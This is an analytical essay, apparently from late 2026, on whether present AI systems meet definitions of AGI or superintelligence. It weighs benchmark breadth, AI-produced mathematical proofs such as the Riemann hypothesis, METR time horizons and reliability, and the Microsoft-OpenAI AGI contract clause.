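Combining the best scores on every test would also exaggerate AI's breadth, because no single system has achieved them all. The scores for mathematics and business workflows would come from Astra, Humanity's Last Exam from Fable 5.1 (65.0%), and freelance projects from Fable 5.2. Driving would come from Waymo, whose research comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers is also on AGI Society's list.

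Several systems together can cover many more tasks than any one of them. If each of ten systems could do a different random half of all human tasks, the ten together would cover about 99.9% of the tasks, although none could do more than half. But a task that required two of these abilities at once might be beyond all ten. For example, a delivery driver who has to settle a dispute with a customer needs to be able to drive and negotiate.

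Several models can sometimes count as one system. If software passes each task to the right model without a person's help, an employer may not care how many models are inside. But the combination must already exist and work, including on tasks that need several of its parts.

A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, includes a rule about this. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and wrote that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks cover three levels of human ability:

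| Expected of | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

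Ten separate systems would not count as a general system. People may adapt a system to each task, since a person would also need to prepare before writing a screenplay. But they may use only modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. This seems a reasonable compromise because it allows training and tools, but not building a new machine for each task.

According to a Physics Forums discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September 2026 that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Some of them now look close. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, its model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours. The bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one proof isn't enough, but this one is much longer and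 harder than most. According to Hinchcliffe, about 1,000 agents worked on it together. If they were all copies of one model, they added labour and speed more than breadth, and it seems fair to credit the model.

Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and the arithmetic supports this. A system that could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would succeed at only six tasks. To reach eight, it would also need to do two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability. Most people could manage four at best. An AI could therefore fail the bet and still be as general as a person, although being unable to follow the plot of a film would be good evidence that it is less general.

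### Whether physical tasks should count

Marcus and Brundage left tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen out of their bet because hardware progress is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. These are sensible reasons for limiting a bet, but physical tasks also require intelligence. Finding the cups in a stranger's kitchen takes vision, planning and some knowledge of how people arrange their homes.

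AI is improving at this kind of work, at least in simulation. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8% on a test of controlling two simulated robot arms, which Anthropic ran itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that real robots still struggled in unstructured environments. Self-driving cars are an exception, with many already on the road and promising early safety records.

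When a robot fails to make coffee, its hands may be too clumsy or its software may be unable to choose the right next step. A person could test this by operating the same robot by remote control, seeing only through its cameras. If the person could make the coffee and the AI could not, the robot's body would be good enough, and the failure would count as a cognitive gap. If neither could, the test would reveal little about the AI's intelligence.

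Whether a general system must perform physical tasks depends on the definition. Physical tasks clearly belong in a definition about replacing workers, since physical work such as plumbing, nursing and cooking is a large part of the economy. A definition about cognitive ability can leave out strength and dexterity, but it should still include the perception and planning that people use while moving.

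### People have gaps too

Hardly anyone can design an engagement ring, draw a floor plan and animate an advertisement, so it is unfair to call AI narrow for failing at some of this specialised work. Fable 5.2's 99 projects are impressive for the same reason. But people's gaps are mostly in things they have never learned. Professionals can usually finish jobs in their own trade, whereas AI can do the difficult part of a job and then fail at a part the professional finds easy. An employer can more easily plan around an architect who can't compose music than one who draws an excellent building but fakes the floor plan.

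Another reply is that a good harness can supply what the model lacks. Bauschard points out that people rely on tools too. For example, OpenAI has added a feature to Codex, its programming agent, that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details it didn't write down. This should help with long projects.

But the Remote Labor Index already used strong harnesses. In the mid-2026 tests, each model had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. Fable 5 still fell short on 84% of the projects. It therefore lacked some of the abilities it needed, or at least the testers had no harness that could supply them.

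The strongest reason to doubt that any gap will last is how quickly others have closed. Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6's score on AutomationBench. On a test of reading printed string quartets, it scored 0.84 out of 1, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.19. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Part of the early rise may have come from better harnesses and larger budgets, since the testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other new models $50. The pace can't continue for long, because two more doublings from 41.3% would take the score past 100%.

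Fast progress is a good reason to expect that a list of gaps will soon be out of date, but it doesn't support the claim that present systems are *already* general, because they still have those gaps today.

### Which definitions the gaps defeat

Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Whether the "almost" is necessary depends on the definition:

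| Definition | Effect of the gaps |
|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (high-level machine intelligence) | Defeated, since one failure is enough |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met on the evidence so far |
| At least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks (Competent AGI) | Not shown, and nobody has tested the whole range |
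| Everything people can typically do (Legg) | Defeated by any everyday cognitive task that AI cannot do |
| Broad and strong ability in several domains (Chen and colleagues) | Still standing |
| Exceeds nearly all individuals on most tasks (weak superintelligence) | Still standing if specialised tasks make up most of the list |

AI falls short of the charter's standard because the comparison is with people who are good at their jobs. The standard requires AI to outperform these people, but even the best system matched the professional on fewer than half of the freelance projects. The index contains only remote work, so including plumbing and nursing would probably lower the result. But freelance projects are not representative even of desk work, and AI might do better on more routine jobs.

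Testing whether an AI meets Legg's definition requires a different kind of evidence. Most adults can't model a ring in 3D, so an AI that can't do it hasn't failed at something people can typically do. Todd's examples from early 2026, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, are more relevant, but they need to be retested on newer models. Many benchmarks concentrate on expert work, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can do what nearly everyone can. Marcus and Brundage's bet includes four tasks that they expect ordinary adults to be able to do, and those would be a better place to start.

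## Depth: how far the best results exceed the best humans

An AI can lack many everyday skills and still outperform every person at its strongest ones. Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of how far ahead it can be, because a proof is either valid or not, and every mathematician who has tried to solve a famous open problem has failed. Between September and December 2026, AI settled several of these problems.

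### Problems that specialists could not solve

The best known was the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and conjectured that all its zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if he was right, we have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians tried and failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, according to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

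The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, experts certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, compiled, and proved exactly that statement. Several independent proof checkers also accepted it.

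Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One concerns walking along the edges of a polyhedron. On a cube, three edges are enough to get from any corner to any other. Three is also the number of faces minus the number of dimensions (6 − 3), and in 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether this limit holds for every polyhedron in any number of dimensions (Kim and Santos, 2009, *An update on the Hirsch conjecture*). Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. Specialists then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which sets a much looser limit, such as the square or cube of the number of faces. OpenAI proved that no limit of this kind holds either.

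The other problem is about linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet with enough of every nutrient. An efficient method for all such problems has existed since 1979, but it may need more steps when the numbers have more digits. The mathematician Stephen Smale asked, in his list of problems for the next century, whether an efficient method could avoid this, and OpenAI found one that does.

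On 4 December OpenAI also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) calls "the last great problem of geometric topology". The conjecture says that any four-dimensional space that matches a sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. Mathematicians had settled the other main versions of Poincaré's question between 1961 and 2003, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) lists this as the only one left. Mathematicians had tried for decades to build a counterexample, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of one counterexample. OpenAI also argues in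 its papers that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

### Who outperformed whom

These results put AI ahead of any individual mathematician at solving open problems. OpenAI's results alone cover topology and optimization, and hardly anyone does leading research in both. Whether AI has also outperformed the whole profession depends partly on how much help it had.

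Claude had a lot of human help with the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months, and it was an expert and an AI together that outperformed the profession. This also suggests that Claude had not yet reached the rung of the relative-ability ladder at which human advice stops helping.

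OpenAI's models seem to have needed less help. In October the company released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Two of OpenAI's November results can be compared unusually directly with the work of groups of people. Gil Kalai ran two Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem together in public. The first, in 2010, tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The second, in 2015 and 2016, tried to prove the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns in large collections of sets. Neither succeeded. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day. This is good evidence that AI can beat a group of experts who pool their ideas, though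 a Polymath project is far smaller than the effort in Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, which is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

The failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 160 years also doesn't show that the profession could never have proved it. Many of the people who tried worked on it briefly, alone or without tools that later mathematicians invented, and nobody ever assigned an entire field to the problem for a decade.

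AI could use those later tools. OpenAI gave two proofs that the smooth Poincaré conjecture is false, and one uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined in a paper published in 2022. The comparison is still fair, because human mathematicians also build on their predecessors, and topologists had the same paper but had not resolved the conjecture.

A more serious doubt is whether AI has good ideas or just searches faster than people can. One of OpenAI's September results is useful evidence. It concerns how many colours are needed to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours.

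OpenAI has also ruled out five colours, with a proof in two steps. The first shows that if any colouring with five colours existed, a more regular one would too. The second shows that no such regular colouring exists. Earlier mathematicians had studied similar regular colourings but had not found a way to use them to draw conclusions about all colourings. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) says that when he heard about the result, he assumed OpenAI had found a larger network. He concludes that searching had reached its limits and that OpenAI found the new approach the problem needed.

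### Where AI is still stuck

AI has not found such an approach to every problem. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its *rank* is the number of independent starting solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank, reaching 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024.

Claude beat this record in days, Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November, people using AI had searched about 10 billion billion curves and found three with a rank of at least 32, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. But they found all the new curves with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks answering this would take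 "some kind of genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

The column's headline rightly calls this evidence of "AI's current limits", since AI extended the search enormously without answering the deeper question. But people haven't answered it either, so AI is level with the profession on this question. The same is true of whether the plane needs six colours or seven. Some of the most famous problems also remained open in late November, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

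Depth is also different from usefulness. Huiberts says the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has little practical relevance. The smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction has so many dimensions that writing down the number would take 10 billion billion digits, and companies' optimization software relies on tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover. Someone who judged AI by its economic value would give this result almost no weight, although it answered a question that specialists had been unable to answer.

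### Medical diagnosis

Outside mathematics, it is harder to find a case in which AI has beaten an entire profession. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI gives the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026):

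| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the hard cases, the physicians got 64 out of 100 wrong even though they could consult reference materials, while the AI got 17 wrong. The emergency cases matter more for everyday medicine, because journals tend to publish unusual cases. The AI's lead on the emergency cases was smaller, but still 33 percentage points.

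Even so, the study compared the AI with generalists. A hospital would send many of the hard cases to a specialist, and the study does not show that the AI would beat the best specialist in each disease. A group of physicians might also do better than one. If four physicians each had a 36% chance of being right and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would find the correct diagnosis in 83% of cases, the same as the AI. In practice the figure would be lower, because a case that misleads one physician will often mislead another. The group would also have to recognise which member was right.

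The researchers could mark a diagnosis right or wrong only because doctors had already worked out what was the matter with the patient, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had no known answer to check against. The study shows that AI can be far better than the typical generalist, but it could not have shown that AI can diagnose patients whose illness no doctor could identify.

A simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work. Neither the AI nor the physicians had to feel a patient's abdomen, notice that someone winced when sitting down, or persuade a frightened patient to have a test. They also didn't have to decide whom to see first in a crowded emergency department, or treat the illness and watch for signs that the diagnosis was wrong. Some of these skills might widen the AI's lead and others might reverse it. Testing them would require a trial with real patients.

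### Superhuman at what?

Definitions of superintelligence also require breadth, and mathematics and diagnosis are only two fields. Solving problems that no mathematician could solve makes a system superhuman in one domain, but doesn't by itself make it superintelligent. Claude can also write reports, translate and program, so it is a general system that is superhuman in at least one domain, unlike a chess engine, which is superhuman but narrow. This is what we would expect from AI with a jagged profile.

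The size of the domain is also unclear. In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI could solve major outstanding problems in many areas. But they argued that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, which is conceptual understanding. When someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians normally spend years discussing the proof, simplifying it and isolating its new ideas, until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists worry that AI will mass-produce answers without this process. Their declaration is about the health of mathematics, not the definition of superintelligence, but it draws attention to how much of a mathematician's work the new results leave out.

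| Part of the work | Who can judge it | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving or refuting a conjecture | A computer | Has beaten the whole profession on several famous problems |
| Inventing a method | A computer can check that the proof works, but mathematicians must judge whether the method is useful elsewhere | At least one new approach, in the colouring of the plane |
| Explaining a result | Readers | Nobody has a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
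| Choosing a question | Other mathematicians, sometimes decades later | People posed all the problems above |

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far apart the first and third rows can be. We know from the proof that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish it.

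AI may be weaker at explaining than at proving because training works best on answers that a computer can check. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Sanderson (2026) describes a "motivated explanation", which shows how someone might have thought of an idea and why the theorem was worth stating. It may even begin with a slightly wrong idea. Lean is software that checks proofs, but whether an explanation succeeds is partly a matter of judgement, so Sanderson argues that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations".

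The choice of questions is even harder to judge. Hirsch's question was a good one because mathematicians learned a great deal from it over the following decades. A computer could have generated thousands of other statements about polyhedra in 1957, but no proof checker could have identified the one worth working on.

### Whether mathematicians have moved the standard

One reply is that mathematicians began to play down problem-solving only when machines became better at it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, makes a version of this complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have always rewarded people for producing results. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines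 for producing it efficiently.

Not all mathematicians accept that problem-solving is only a proxy. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who try to understand in order to solve problems. He had described the same spectrum 25 years earlier. For mathematicians at the problem-solving end, solving problems is the aim, and AI has achieved it.

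In the same pair of responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that the meaning of "understanding" has also changed over time. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and may be too long for any one person to absorb fully. Requiring a single person to understand all of a result would exclude some of the profession's own achievements.

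But the medallists' standard is older than large language models. Sanderson cites an essay, written three decades before them, in which Bill Thurston, another Fields medallist, proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. The standard for superintelligence hasn't changed either, since Bostrom's 1998 definition already excluded a machine that only proved theorems.

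Anyone who treated the Riemann hypothesis as the test of whether AI could outdo mathematicians at proving theorems but now says the proof doesn't count can fairly be accused of moving the standard, because AI has passed that test. But the accusation is unfair to people who say that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, since they have said so for decades.

Another problem with using the medallists' standard to measure AI is that human understanding depends on people as well as on machines. An AI could understand a theorem perfectly, in whatever sense a machine can, and still add nothing to human understanding if no one had time to study its work. That would be a loss for mathematics, but we would learn little from it about how intelligent the AI was. A fairer test would measure how well the AI can explain things to people who try to learn from it.

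Researchers could run such a test now. They could give one group of graduate students an AI's explanation of a theorem and another group a leading specialist's, without revealing which was which, and see which group did better on related problems. To test how well AI systems choose questions, they could ask the systems and mathematicians to propose research problems, mix the lists and see which problems led to the most fruitful work. This test might take ten years, and by then the systems that took part would be long out of date.

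## Reliability: succeeding once and succeeding every time

A mathematician has to prove a theorem only once, however many attempts fail first, but a pharmacist has to read every prescription correctly. AI's results on famous problems also needed only one success, so they are poor evidence of how often the same systems would succeed at everyday work.

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence don't specify a required success rate. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the likely start of AGI in its charter's sense. But the charter's "highly autonomous" systems could fail one time in two or one time in a thousand and still fit the definition. *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to beat the paper's imagined experts reliably, but gives no success rate either.

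This omission can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system qualifies if it can do tasks that take a professional eight hours. By Huxiu's figures, Astra's time horizon is about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. Astra would therefore qualify if the definition required a 50% success rate, but not if it required 80%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon at METR. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, most of which involve software. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The curve falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

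A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the AI works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The professionals are new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner.

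*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

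The trend is more certain than the individual figures. As of its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Faisal notes that human times in the newest set are also mostly estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

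Huxiu's figures for Astra need particular caution because Huxiu is a news site and did not run the tests. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had already estimated about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model seven months older than Astra. Faisal names Astra as one of the models that can finish week-long tasks. The calculations below assume Huxiu's figures are right.

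### What a constant failure rate would predict

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to fail. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task only about 37% of the time, because 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. An improvement that would be hard to notice on a single step can therefore more than double how often the agent finishes the task.

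In 2025 Toby Ord applied this idea to time horizons. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive material:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* is the 50% horizon. *P* is 80% when *t* is 0.32 times *h*. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon should therefore be nearly four hours, more than three times Huxiu's 70 minutes.

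Older models also fell short of this prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. Astra's ratio would be about 0.10. The table compares the half-life model with a METR-style curve drawn through Huxiu's two figures.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on a curve through Huxiu's figures |
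|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

Nobody has measured the 19-second figure, and it may be far off. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

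The wide gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes suggests that Astra's success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. If small slips adding up over time were its main problem, it would almost always succeed at short tasks and almost never at very long ones. On the curve through Huxiu's figures, it fails one 70-minute task in five but would still complete about one 120-hour task in five. With a constant failure rate per hour, it would complete only about one in 1,000.

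Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with task length. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that took two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the range where difficulty barely rises with length, so a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

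### Failing sometimes and failing always

METR's repeated runs give more direct evidence that the kind of task matters. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 50% can hide very different patterns, as these three invented systems show:

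| System | Average success | Succeeds at least once in six attempts | Succeeds all six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an even chance at every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Always does half the tasks and never the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always does a third, never does a third, and has an even chance at the rest | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The first system could do nearly any task for someone willing to try repeatedly and able to recognise a good result. The second is perfectly *consistent*, meaning it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. An employer could depend on it completely for half the work if its failures were also *predictable*, so that the employer knew beforehand which half to give it.

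A reliable system should also be *robust*, meaning that small changes in its circumstances don't change the outcome. Astra was not robust to a change of harness on ARC-AGI-3, where its score dropped from 99.9% to 62.7% (EconoTimes, 2026).

An agent can also avoid failures by recognising what it doesn't know. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the user asked for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Asking early matters more as agents take on longer tasks, because a wrong assumption at the start can waste days of work. But OpenAI chose the example, so we don't know how often Astra asks when it should.

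### Work without an answer key

The horizons so far come from tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November report also covers tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the best recent evaluation designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

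That same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate this difference. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

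This evidence is important because it comes from real work, but it may make AI look worse than it is. Naam's critics have suggested that some of the tasks were impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, no system could succeed more than 75% of the time, so even a very capable one would have no 80% horizon. The companies could find out how much this matters by giving skilled people a sample of the same requests.

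### A shop run by an AI

Managing a business tests reliability over months. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Huxiu attributes the loss to the AI's poor judgement, such as falling behind on the rent and approving leave without thinking it through.

These examples don't fully explain the loss. The shop owed the rent either way, so paying late would add to the loss only through fees or penalties. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and one shop is too little evidence that a person would have done better. Still, most adults could manage to pay the rent on time and check who is available to work, and one might expect the same of an AI that can prove theorems.

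The calculation with 100 steps is a poor model of a shop, because one mistake doesn't usually ruin everything. A manager who made 50 small decisions a day would make 6,000 in 120 days. Even if 99% of them were right, 60 would be wrong, and hardly any human manager has a perfect record either. The harm depends on how serious each mistake is and how soon the manager notices it. A missed rent payment is easy to put right in the first week, but after four months the shop could lose its lease.

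### People fail too, and both can check their work

People also make mistakes, so it would be unfair to require perfection from AI. METR's method already underestimates AI in one way, because it times only the people who succeed. If half the people who attempt a two-hour task give up, it is harder than a two-hour task that everyone finishes. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised AI time horizons by 28–47%. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. According to a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the success rates of AI models since Claude Opus 4.5 fall about as quickly.

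The fair standard is therefore how often people succeed at the same task. People might solve a hard programming problem 60% of the time, but they pay the rent close to 100% of the time.

Checking and retrying can also make an unreliable agent much more reliable. Suppose the agent with 100 steps gets each one right 99% of the time, and a perfect checker catches every error and lets it retry that step once. Its success rate rises to 99.99% on each step, which raises its success rate on the whole task from 37% to 99%. If the checker catches only half of the errors, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. Mathematics comes close to having a perfect checker. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, so AI can produce trustworthy proofs even if most of its attempts fail.

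But retries don't help with tasks at which a system always fails. Even with unlimited retries and a perfect checker, GPT-5 would succeed on at most about two-thirds of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Retries are also impossible in work such as running a shop, where nobody can go back four months and try again.

Another reply is that reliability will improve as horizons grow. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher rates. Astra's 80% horizon would have to grow about tenfold to reach 12 hours, which would take about a year if it doubled every 3.6 months. But Huxiu's figures suggest a slower pace. They imply that in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, the 50% horizon grew more than fivefold but the 80% horizon grew less than threefold. At the slower rate, the tenfold increase would take nearly two and a half years.

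Progress may be slower still outside software and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on measures where computers can easily check the answers, but warned that there may be no such acceleration on other tasks.

### Part of intelligence, or a condition for replacing workers?

Some people would count reliability as part of intelligence, because a student who can solve a type of equation on Monday but not on Tuesday hasn't mastered it. Others would say that intelligence is what a system can do at its best, just as we admire mathematicians for their best theorems rather than for the share of their ideas that worked. On this second view, a system's success rate matters only to people who depend on its work.

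The ability to notice and correct one's own mistakes seems to be part of intelligence, and Morris et al. and Burnell et al. both include this kind of self-knowledge in their accounts of general ability. But the required success rate varies by job. A researcher with one brilliant idea in a hundred could be very valuable, while no airline would employ a pilot who crashed once in a hundred flights. A definition of AGI based on replacing workers therefore has to set a success rate for each kind of work, and the rate competent workers achieve is a sensible choice.

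If only a system's best performance counts, unreliability does little to undermine the claim that present systems are a weak superintelligence. If reliability counts too, supporters of the claim have to show that AI succeeds more often than nearly all individuals on most tasks. That seems likely for recalling facts or translating between rare languages, because most people can't do these things at all. It is much harder to show for everyday tasks, because a system that paid the rent on time 95% of the time would do worse than many tenants.

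Stronger definitions of superintelligence leave less room for this kind of failure. Under Yudkowsky's definition, people can almost never think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the system's own plan. An AI shop manager that could be helped by a reminder to pay the rent would not meet that standard, even if it had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

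## What depends on the words, and proposals to replace them

A vague definition does more harm when money or law depends on it than it does in conversation. For nearly seven years, some of Microsoft's rights under a contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Politicians and campaigners have also written definitions of superintelligence that could affect what companies may build.

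### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only what it called its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be*, once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, the new system would fall outside Microsoft's licences. Huxiu describes this exclusion as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission, because investors could profit from everything up to AGI, but AGI itself would be too important to belong to one company.

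The contract did define AGI, although Huxiu also says it never made clear what AGI was. The 36-page agreement became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Like OpenAI's charter, which has almost exactly the same wording, the contract left unclear what "most" meant and which humans to compare the system with. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would make that decision too early.

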